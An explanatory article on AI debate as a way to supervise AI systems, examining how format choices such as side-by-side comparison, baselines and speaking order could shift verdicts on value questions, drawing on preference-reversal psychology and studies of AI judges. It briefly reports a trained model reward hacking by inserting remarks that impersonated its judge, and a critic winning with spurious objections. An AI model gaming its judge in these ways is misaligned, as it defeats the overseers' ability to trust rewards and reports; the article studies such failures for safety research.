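# How the format of an AI debate can shape verdicts on value questions: side-by-side comparison, baselines and speaking order

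## What does a debate format fix before anyone speaks?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. AI safety researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check unaided. A judge who could not have found a mistake in a long proof may still recognise it once a rival system points it out.

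Before a debate starts, someone must choose its format: which answers are in play, who speaks when, how long the exchange lasts and what the judge must decide. On a mathematical question, a poor format makes the verdict less accurate, and an experimenter can measure the loss against the known answer. Whether a hospital should give up some privacy to catch more cancers is a value question, meaning one about what is better or right, on which people may differ even when they agree on the facts. A format could change the verdict on such a question without leaving a visible error.

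### From a thought experiment to a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Developers were already training AI systems on human judgments of their answers, but this method stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Their proposed solution was a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The judge's instruction can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

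Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of what favours either place, only a single line of attack and defence, on the assumption that strong debaters will pick the line that matters most. The method also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won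 on 88.9% of the images.

Many later experimenters skipped the training and had existing models, or people, debate in front of a judge. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. Results have been mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick the true one of two statements about unfamiliar technologies. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested programming and logic problems and found that adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings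 of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests that idea. The team trained one Google DeepMind model both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, as the author, and to criticise them, as the critic. A weaker model, which the team kept unchanged, acted as judge. It read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy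 fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed there. This closed roughly 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the true answers.

The success depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a parallel experiment by another team, in which training by debate made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

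So the rules already matter a good deal in mathematics, and they may come to matter more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the blog post that accompanied the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI models to supply the rewards that train the next generation. People would design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules instead of judging answers directly. The format would then be one of the main places where human values enter.

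### What the designer sets

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave a mathematical description of debate that separates the things a designer generally cannot change, such as the state of the world, from the "design elements" that a designer can. Their list, with the order of turns added from their definition of the game itself, comes to this:

- **The question and the permitted answers.** A designer may, for example, allow only "yes" and "no".
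- **The rules of argument.** These cover the language that the debaters use and the statements open to them at each point, such as a ban on repetition.
- **The order of turns.** In the basic game both debaters choose their answers at the same moment and then alternate. One variant lets a debater see the opponent's answer before choosing.
- **The stopping rule.** The debate may end after a fixed number of rounds, or when the judge finds that neither side has anything relevant to add.
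- **The judge's means of checking.** The judge may be able to verify one fact, or compare two restaurants by their menus.
- **The reward.** This rule turns the outcome into gains and losses for the debaters.

An invented case shows how much these settings leave open. A hospital must decide how it may use patient records in its cancer screening. Under Policy A, it asks patients before using their records and finds 200 cancers early each year. Under Policy B, it uses the records without asking and finds 300. The policies are otherwise alike. One AI system argues for A and another for B, and both systems and the judge accept these figures.

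The designer first has to decide what the judge compares. The judge can weigh A and B side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation. Or one judge can consider A alone and another B alone, each asking how good the policy is, which is called separate evaluation. Side by side, anyone can see that 300 is more than 200. A judge who reads only about Policy A has to work out whether 200 early diagnoses is a good result for a hospital, with no other figure to compare it with. A trial in mathematics hints that this choice matters. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once and asked for the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read a single solution. The trial was preliminary and had no critic, so it is weak evidence about debate. The designer also sets the list of permitted answers, and a compromise policy cannot win if it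 is left off that list.

A debate format can also set a baseline, the option that stands unless the other side makes its case. "Which policy should the hospital have?" sets no baseline. "Should the hospital replace Policy A with Policy B?" makes A the baseline, and reversing the question would make it B. The policies and the figures are the same in all three versions. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge decided whether to accept or reject one proposed solution, with no rival solution to consider. A designer who uses that format for the hospital must choose which policy to present for criticism and decide what an undecided judge should do.

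The last of the three choices is the speaking order. In each round of a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying, while in a simultaneous debate both sides write without seeing the other's argument for that round. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous debate because earlier work had found that sequential debate can favour the second speaker, an advantage that Kovařík and Carey also derive in a simplified model. Simultaneous arguments still have to appear on the page in some order, so Carro and colleagues produced two versions of every debate, with the order of the arguments in each round swapped.

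### Presentation and preference

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a chooser, including their grouping, order and default. Every canteen has one, because it has to put the food out in some order, whether fruit or cakes come first. In a debate, the choice architecture consists of the pair compared, the baseline and the speaking order. Unlike the food in a canteen, debaters can adapt to the arrangement. A system that speaks last can shape its whole argument around the weakest point in its opponent's, and a system that defends the baseline can concentrate on raising doubts about change.

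How much the format affects a verdict depends on whether the judge already has a preference. A person with a nut allergy will reject the walnut cake wherever it stands. A constructed preference, however, is one that a person forms while answering a question, so it depends on how the question is put. Few people have already decided how many early diagnoses would justify using records without permission. If asked about the hospital, most would have to form a view from the material in front of them, and the format determines part of that material. But a judge already convinced that hospitals must always ask permission would probably choose A under any format.

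### A verdict without an answer key

Kovařík and Carey measure the quality of a debate by its error, which is the winning answer's distance from the truth. The correct answer has a distance of zero. In one example, they treat the question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial as having a correct answer that a compelling lie might defeat. For the question of where to eat, they suggest the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be at each restaurant.

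That works well enough for one diner. At the hospital, it is unclear whose dissatisfaction should count, or how to weigh a patient who resents the use of her records against a patient whose tumour the doctors found in time. Anyone who assigns the distances must first decide how much consent matters relative to early diagnoses, which is the question the debate was supposed to answer. Suppose a change in speaking order moves the judge from A to B. If A and B were incompatible answers to a mathematics problem, at least one would be wrong, and the answer key would show which. But a reasonable person could hold either verdict about the hospital, and neither looks defective when read alone.

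Irving and colleagues, who helped develop debate, granted early on that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists as an open question whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law, said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the 2024 experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers. The same limit applies to the 2026 training results. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains, which lack an "objective truth anchor", an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk.

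In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that debate should approximate what a person would conclude after thinking about a question very carefully for a very long time, with all the counterarguments in view. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. If every value question had one such conclusion, that conclusion would be the answer key, and a format that pulled the judge away from it would be causing errors. But two careful people might reach different conclusions, and Irving conceded of such long reflection that "We don't have access to that at all."

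He also gave an example that suggests a more practical test. Researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names drew more replies than those with black-sounding names. The name should have made no difference, so the gap shows that something went wrong even if nobody knows who deserved the job. One can test a debate in the same way, by changing only the format and counting the verdicts.

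### The format effect

The format effect is the change in the probability of a verdict when the format changes while the options, debaters and judge stay the same. For the verdict in favour of Policy A:

format effect = P(A wins under format 2) − P(A wins under format 1)

The definition uses probabilities because a judge may not give the same verdict every time. An AI model can return different votes on the same text, so Kenton and colleagues took eight votes. For human judges, the probability is the share of comparable people who would choose A.

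Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A wins 46 of 100 debates when its advocate speaks first and 58 of 100 when its advocate speaks last. The estimated format effect is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. A thousand debates in each format would reduce the standard error to about 2 points. If the effect is real, it changes which side usually wins, whereas a 12-point rise in A's share from 80% to 92% would not. The estimate can't show which format is distorted, because it compares the two formats with each other and not with a correct answer.

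The same debaters can make different arguments in different formats, because an advocate who has read the opponent's case will write something different from one who has not. The format effect includes that difference. To isolate how presentation affects the judge, an experimenter has to hold the text fixed as well. The swapped versions that Carro and colleagues made allow this for the order of arguments on the page.

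In training, a format effect would affect the reward. Under the rule that Kenton and colleagues used, where reward is the share of the judge's votes, a 12-point effect adds an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, each time the model argues for A. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that after training they keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. A model trained this way on value questions might therefore keep recommending the policy that the format favoured, to users who never see a debate. Kenton and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so we cannot tell from their results whether this would happen.

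## Why can seeing two options side by side reverse which one people prefer?

A judge who reads only about the hospital's Policy A has less information than one who reads about A and B together. Psychologists have studied this difference since the early 1990s, often by asking students to price everyday goods. In many of their experiments, people who saw two options side by side favoured one, but when separate groups each saw only one option, the other option got the higher ratings or prices. Researchers call this a preference reversal between joint and separate evaluation.

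### Dictionaries, ice cream and dinner plates

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students read about both and stated how much they would pay for each. The rest read that the shop had only one dictionary and stated how much they would pay for it.

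Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger, torn one. Among students who saw only one dictionary, the average offer was higher for the smaller, intact one. That second difference was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was highly significant. Every student answered with a price, so a difference in the type of question can't explain the reversal. Most earlier preference reversals came from comparing answers to two types of question, such as choosing between gambles and naming a selling price for each.

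Because a reasonable buyer could want either dictionary, Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, used pairs in which one option was simply worth more. In one experiment, 69 students imagined wanting ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Hsee repeated the experiment with 98 students, using life-sized drawings without measurements, in which the larger serving exactly filled its cup.

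Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer of the larger set would therefore get seven more usable pieces and could throw the broken ones away.

| What the students priced | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen side by side |
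|---|---|---|
| Ice cream: 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Ice cream: 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Life-sized drawing: larger serving | $1.80 | $2.02 |
| Life-sized drawing: smaller serving | $2.23 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware: 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware: 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

In all three experiments, students offered more for the option with less in it when they saw only one option, but more for the other option when they saw both. With the ice cream, this change came mostly from students offering less for the heaped cup. With the dinnerware, it came mainly from students offering more for the larger set, because its broken saucers mattered less once they could count the extra pieces they would gain.

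Hsee points out that no student who saw a single option knowingly preferred less to more. Each gave an answer that seemed sensible for that option, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the groups.

### How comparison changes what counts

Hsee explains the reversal by evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given level of an attribute is good or bad without a comparison. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, even though they understand the number and know that more is better.

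Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, set out the argument in general form. For the dictionaries, it can be written as a sum. Let f be the impression that a number of entries makes on someone who sees only that dictionary, and g the impression that its cover makes. The advantage of the larger dictionary, judged alone, is then:

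advantage = [f(20,000) − f(10,000)] + [g(torn) − g(intact)]

If people who see only one dictionary can't judge its number of entries, f is nearly flat and the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket is negative, so the intact dictionary comes out ahead. Side by side, people can see that one dictionary has twice as many entries, and the first bracket becomes large. The second hardly changes, because people already knew that a torn cover was bad. The total turns positive, favoring the torn dictionary, if the extra entries matter enough to the buyer. A buyer who cared mostly about the cover would prefer the intact dictionary in both conditions.

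The shape of f depends on what people know, so the same number can be hard for one person to evaluate and easy for another. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. She had taken an exam that the students had never heard of, and each student saw only one of four scores (1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400). Among students who were told nothing else, the average ratings for the four scores fell between 5.1 and 5.8, with no statistically significant differences. Students who knew that the average score was 1,250 gave average ratings of about 4.6 or 4.7 to the two scores below it and 6.4 or 6.8 to the two above. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the average rating rose from 3.0 for the lowest score to 8.3 for the highest.

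If unfamiliar numbers cause the reversal, explaining them should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. They valued the 20-disc machine more when the machines were seen separately ($256 against $212), but the 5-disc machine more when they were seen side by side ($228 against $204). Another group was given one more sentence, which said that distortion in most CD changers ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal disappeared in that group, which valued the 5-disc machine more both separately ($222 against $177) and side by side ($222 against $186).

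Hsee also created a reversal by telling students what a score meant. In a study of 98 students, two televisions each had a score for picture clarity and a score for warranty. When the students knew only that higher scores were better, they offered more on average for the television with the clearer picture, whether they saw one television or both. Once they learned that the warranty score was a number of months, those who saw one television tended to offer more for the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the clearer picture.

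The CD changer experiment is the best evidence that evaluability causes these reversals, because Hsee varied only what the students knew. However, all of these studies were small, and the students gave only hypothetical prices.

### From goods to public values

Some of the experiments that Hsee and colleagues review are much closer to the hospital's choice. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800. Another gave $500 to each. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the $600 one more acceptable, but when they considered them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People find it hard to judge whether $600 is a good result without another settlement to compare it with, but they easily notice and dislike unequal treatment.

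Lowenthal found the same pattern with imaginary candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a minor offence, and the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first candidate when they compared the two, but rated the second more favourably when they judged them separately. Like the hospital's policies, these candidates combine an unfamiliar number with a moral attribute that is either present or absent. Yes-or-no attributes are often easy to evaluate alone, because people know there are only two possibilities and which is worse.

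When people see a large number on its own, its size can have little effect on their judgment. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, separate groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a wider problem in which people often base such judgments on how important the cause seems and ignore how much of the good they would get.

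People who see only one option may compare it with others of its kind. Hsee asked 83 students to rate the generosity of a friend who gave them either a $45 scarf, from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat, from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. Students rated the scarf giver as more generous, at 5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is very little for a coat.

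Preferences between public causes can reverse in the same way as preferences between the scarf and the coat. Kahneman and Ritov asked people what they would contribute to reduce skin cancer among farm workers, or to save several Australian mammal species from hunters. People offered more for the farm workers when they saw both problems and more for the mammals when they saw only one. A later study with Schkade found a similar reversal between a cancer that affects the elderly and cyanide fishing on coral reefs. Hsee and colleagues favour the explanation that people who see each problem alone judge the cancer against other threats to human health, where it seems minor, and cyanide fishing against other ecological problems, where it seems serious. Only seeing the two together makes people ask whether a human illness matters more than damage to a reef.

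Preferences between environmental and household goods can also reverse. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer products. People tended to favour better air quality when asked which improvement was more valuable, but consumer products did relatively better when people stated how much they would pay for each. In one pairing, people overwhelmingly chose cleaner air in Denver over adding a video recorder to their television, yet most would pay more for the recorder when they considered the two separately.

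Governments use surveys of this kind to decide what a forest or a clean river is worth. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, concludes that these surveys partly create the values they are supposed to measure, so their designers should think of themselves as architects building a defensible expression of value rather than archaeologists uncovering one that was already there.

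### Hiring

Hsee asked 112 students to set a salary for a programmer who would use an unfamiliar computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. They knew what a good grade was at their own university, but they had no idea how many KY programs a competent person writes, so they found it hard to judge a candidate's experience without another candidate for comparison.

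An attribute can also be easy to judge even though it shouldn't affect the decision. Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, give the example of a good-looking applicant who beats a more experienced, plain-looking one when employers see them separately, but loses when employers see them together. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) similarly found that evaluators relied more on gender stereotypes when they judged candidates separately, and more on each candidate's past performance when they compared them.

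Most people would call that an improvement, since a candidate's gender should not have counted. The same conclusion doesn't carry over to the hospital case, because permission is a legitimate reason to prefer Policy A. A format that gives permission less weight has not clearly removed a bias.

### Moral dilemmas in pairs

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, studied people whose moral intuitions conflict, using two versions of a problem in which a runaway train is about to kill a group of people. In one version, flipping a switch diverts the train onto a track where it kills one bystander. In the other, the switch drops a person from a footbridge into the train's path, which stops the train and kills that person. When people consider only one version, most approve of diverting the train and disapprove of dropping the person, although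 the consequences are identical.

Philosophers often defend this difference with the principle that one may sometimes accept a person's death as a side effect but may not use it as a means. Barak-Corren and colleagues found that people who considered the two versions together rejected that principle. Some moved towards acting in both cases, because more people would survive, while others moved towards acting in neither, because acting harms an innocent person. Joint evaluation made people more consistent but did not bring them closer to agreement, and the team warns that it could polarise moral judgment.

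Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparing two cases pushes people to find a rule they can state and defend. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but the distinction between means and side effects is not. In earlier research, a large majority of people could not explain why they had judged the two cases differently.

In follow-up studies, people who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was more aversive. The hospital can adopt only one of its two policies, so its choice is closer to these studies than to the main comparison, in which people judged two separate dilemmas and could approve of both actions or neither. If both policies are open to moral objection, the follow-up studies suggest that people choosing directly between them would favour the one with the larger benefit. But many people would see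 nothing wrong with Policy A, and someone who wanted to avoid wrongdoing could choose it.

### Other explanations

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed an explanation for these reversals other than evaluability, which is that people are torn between what they want and what they think they should want. In the dispute between neighbours, a person may want equal treatment because they resent the neighbour getting more, but think it more sensible to take the larger sum. It is easier to follow the resentment when considering only one settlement than when seeing both and having to face the $100 it would cost.

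Hsee and colleagues accept that the want/should account may explain some of the conflicts between money and fairness. They object that it is often difficult to know in advance which attribute people want to consider and which they think they should. When hiring a programmer, for example, the "want" could be good grades or experience. The account also doesn't explain why information about the usual range of distortion removed the reversal for CD changers. In the hospital case, the "want" may differ from judge to judge. One may feel uneasy about the use of private records but think that lives should come first, while another may feel drawn to the extra diagnoses but think that consent should come first. If the account is right, comparison would push the two judges in opposite directions.

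Hsee suggested a related explanation of the Denver result, which is that people may give more weight to reasons they could not easily defend when it is unclear what they ought to do. Someone who prices a video recorder alone does not have to explain why it matters more than a city's air, but someone who sees both options does, and may feel selfish for choosing the recorder. Li and Hsee (2019) later distinguished justifiability from evaluability in *Beyond preference reversal*. The two ideas can point to different remedies. Learning the usual range helps a person judge an unfamiliar number, but it does not make hiring someone for their looks easier to justify.

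Irwin and colleagues attributed their results to the form of the question. People tend to give an attribute more weight when it matches the kind of answer they are asked for, so a question about dollars may favour things that people are used to buying. They also tend to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they work out an exact figure. Both effects could favour cleaner air when people choose between options and count against it when they name a price. The air-quality studies changed the form of the question along with the presentation, so they are weaker evidence about side-by-side viewing than the dinnerware experiment, where everyone named a price.

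Another explanation works even for a judge who knows exactly what the numbers mean. Hsee describes it as a difference in the sums people do. Separately, people value each amount and each extra unit adds a little less than the one before. Side by side, they value the difference between the amounts directly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of finding n cancers early is the square root of n:

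- judged alone: √300 − √200 ≈ 17.3 − 14.1 = 3.2
- judged side by side: √(300 − 200) = 10

The same 100 diagnoses count about three times as much when the options are compared side by side as when each is evaluated separately. Separate evaluation shrinks the difference between options on attributes where both are good or both are bad. It would not shrink the difference on permission if judges see asking as good and not asking as bad.

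Several of these explanations can apply at once. Lu and Hsee defend an extended version of evaluability theory, in which how easily people can judge an attribute depends on the evaluation mode, their knowledge, and whether they have an inborn sense of what is good or bad on that attribute or have to learn it.

### What replications have found

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the 1998 experiments and called the result mostly successful. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about the replication at the SIPS conference in Budapest, gives figures for 403 participants. They are in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by one standard deviation. For people who judged one option alone,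 the advantage of the lesser option was:

- 0.99 for the scarf and coat, against 0.70 in the original
- 0.32 for the ice cream, against 0.74
- 0.76 for the dinnerware, against 0.97

The surprising half of Hsee's finding therefore replicated in all three cases, though the ice cream effect was less than half its original size. A full reversal also needs the half that had seemed obvious, that people who see both options will value the larger one more, and support for this was weaker. The replication is good evidence that a judge can undervalue a large number seen alone, but weaker evidence that showing the options together will always correct this.

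In a related finding, Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare two outcomes exaggerate how differently they would feel about them. A replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, confirmed this in its first study for differences of quantity, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, but not for differences of kind. A catalogue of replications records the overall outcome as mixed. The first study is suggestive for the hospital case, because 200 versus 300 is a difference of quantity and asking versus not asking is a difference of kind.

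### The hospital's two policies

On the evaluability account, a judge who reads only about Policy B will recognise the hospital's use of records without permission as a familiar wrong, without needing another policy for comparison. But the judge will find it hard to tell whether 300 early diagnoses is a lot, just as a judge who reads only about Policy A will with 200. If both judges give a mark out of ten, the difference between their marks will depend mostly on permission, and A should get the higher mark.

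When the policies are side by side, the judge can see that Policy A finds 100 fewer cancers each year than Policy B. Permission still counts, but the judge can now weigh it against that difference. This should lead some judges who would have given A the higher mark when rating the policies separately to choose B instead. To describe this as an effect of format, a designer has to define a win for A when no judge compares the policies. One possible rule is that A wins if its judge gives it a higher mark than another judge gives B. The account implies that A would win more often under that rule than in a direct comparison.

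Background information could narrow the gap, as it did for the exam scores and the CD changers. If similar hospitals find 250 cancers a year on average, 200 looks poor and 300 looks good, even to a judge who sees only one policy. If the average is 150, both figures look good and permission is again likely to decide the verdict. Memory can have a similar effect. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a scale, because someone who considers options one after another may still remember the earlier ones. A judge who reads about A on Monday and B on Tuesday falls between them.

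The prediction also depends on the judge's values. Someone who thinks that 100 diagnoses can never justify using records without permission will prefer A either way. The train dilemmas suggest that a comparison might lead some judges to adopt a firm rule like this about consent, and others to adopt a firm rule about saving lives. The share of verdicts for A could then stay about the same even if many judges changed their minds.

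In the experiments on goods and candidates, people judged short written descriptions, with nobody arguing for either side. An advocate can change what a judge is able to compare. If a judge is considering Policy B alone, its advocate could mention that the alternative finds only 200 cancers.

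## Does a two-sided debate favour the option that looks better in comparison?

A two-sided debate is a form of joint evaluation, because one judge sees both options. If debate judges behave like the students who priced dictionaries and dinnerware, the format should help an option whose main advantage is a quantity. In the hospital example, Policy B would then win more often than if separate judges each heard and scored one side, though it might still lose most debates.

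A judge who already knows what a good figure is, as a cancer specialist might, wouldn't be swayed by the comparison. The effect also depends on the judge keeping both figures in mind, which a debate doesn't guarantee, because the argument can move to another subject. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, Alice and Bob ended up arguing about a passport. An advocate for A who is losing on the numbers has good reason to move the argument to consent and keep it there.

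The comparison must also increase the weight judges give to the number of cancers found more than the weight they give to consent, as the evaluability account predicts. But under Policy A, the hospital asks its patients and still finds 200 cancers. This makes the other policy's failure to ask look avoidable, and some judges may mind it more.

### An advocate can bring the comparison along

In consultancy, the advocate for B can supply the missing comparison by telling the judge that asking for permission would mean 100 fewer early diagnoses a year. That might be enough to remove the reversal, since one sentence of background did so for CD changers.

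The advocate for A would leave that figure out and might mention a hospital that finds only 120 cancers. The $45 scarf seemed generous for its shop, and an advocate can likewise choose a comparison that makes a policy look good. Separate hearings could therefore favour either policy, depending on which reference points the two advocates find. In a two-sided debate, the opponent can answer a flattering reference point with a less flattering one.

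Switching to a two-sided debate should make little difference if both advocates in separate hearings already mention the rival policy's figures. If neither does, the switch should matter about as much as side-by-side comparison did for the dinnerware. The actual effect depends on what the advocates say and how the judge uses it.

### Hearing both sides, together or apart

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of hearing them together. They trained a small language model to argue about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, could not read the story and saw only the quotations that the speakers chose. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The team compared four procedures:

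- **Single consultancy.** One speaker argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The judge was correct in 68% of cases.
- **Ensembled consultancy.** The judge heard the case for each answer in a separate session, and the team averaged the two results. Accuracy was 72%.
- **Double consultancy.** The judge read the speeches for both answers in one text, although neither speaker had seen the other's. Accuracy was 75%.
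- **Debate.** Each speaker read the opponent's opening speech before writing a second one. Accuracy was 77%.

Ensembled consultancy is the closest format to separate evaluation. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being right after hearing A's advocate, and gives B a 70% chance after hearing B's. A 70% chance for B means a 30% chance for A, so A's average is 55% and A wins, even though the judge believed each advocate in turn.

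Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for four of those points, and having both cases in one text accounts for the other three. The remaining two points may not come from rebuttal. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and neither could reply, and Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the judge. They suggest that training against an opponent may have taught the debaters to rely less on empty claims.

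This judge mostly used the debate to compare two cases. That supports the first half of the inference, that debate is joint evaluation in practice as well as in form. It can't support the second half, because we can't tell from accuracy which kinds of answer gain from a comparison. The evidence is also limited to a 2024 model answering questions about what happens in a story.

### AI judges that compare and AI judges that score

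More evidence comes from AI judges that grade other models' answers without any debate. Developers ask these judges either to pick the better of two answers (pairwise judging, which is joint evaluation) or to score each answer on its own (pointwise judging, which is separate evaluation).

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both methods on two sets of answers that people had already judged. One set contained ordinary chatbot answers. In the other, each pair included a deceptive answer, which looked good but did not follow the instruction. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the AI judge agreed with the human choice.

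| AI judge | Ordinary answers, scored alone | Ordinary answers, compared | Deceptive answers, scored alone | Deceptive answers, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

With comparison, all four judges did better on ordinary answers and worse on deceptive ones, though GPT-4o's loss was under two points. The team then read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts from pairwise judging. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and chosen it anyway. Similarly, the students who saw both sets of dinnerware knew that one included broken saucers and offered more for it.

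As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues had the judge assess each answer separately in writing, then compare the answers with those assessments in view. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 36% to 54% but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model that makes the final choice sees the two separate assessments but not the answers.

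In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of answers in which an AI judge preferred one. They rewrote the other to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the content alone. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. The team also made pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. When judges scored these answers separately, the scores were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When the same judges compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

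Comparison made students give less weight to a torn cover, which they could easily judge alone, but it made AI judges give more weight to tone, which should not have counted at all. Both results make sense if comparison gives more weight to whatever is hard to judge in a single option. A judge that reads one confident answer has nothing to compare its confidence with, just as a student who sees one dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a two-sided debate would give more weight to Policy B's extra diagnoses, but it would also favour whichever advocate sounded more certain.

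Some newer judges still respond to presentation. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose the answer that displayed citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, even though both answers had the same substance. A Claude model and a DeepSeek model chose it about half the time. All of these judges compared answers in pairs, so the result can't show whether scoring each answer separately would have prevented GPT-5.5's preference.

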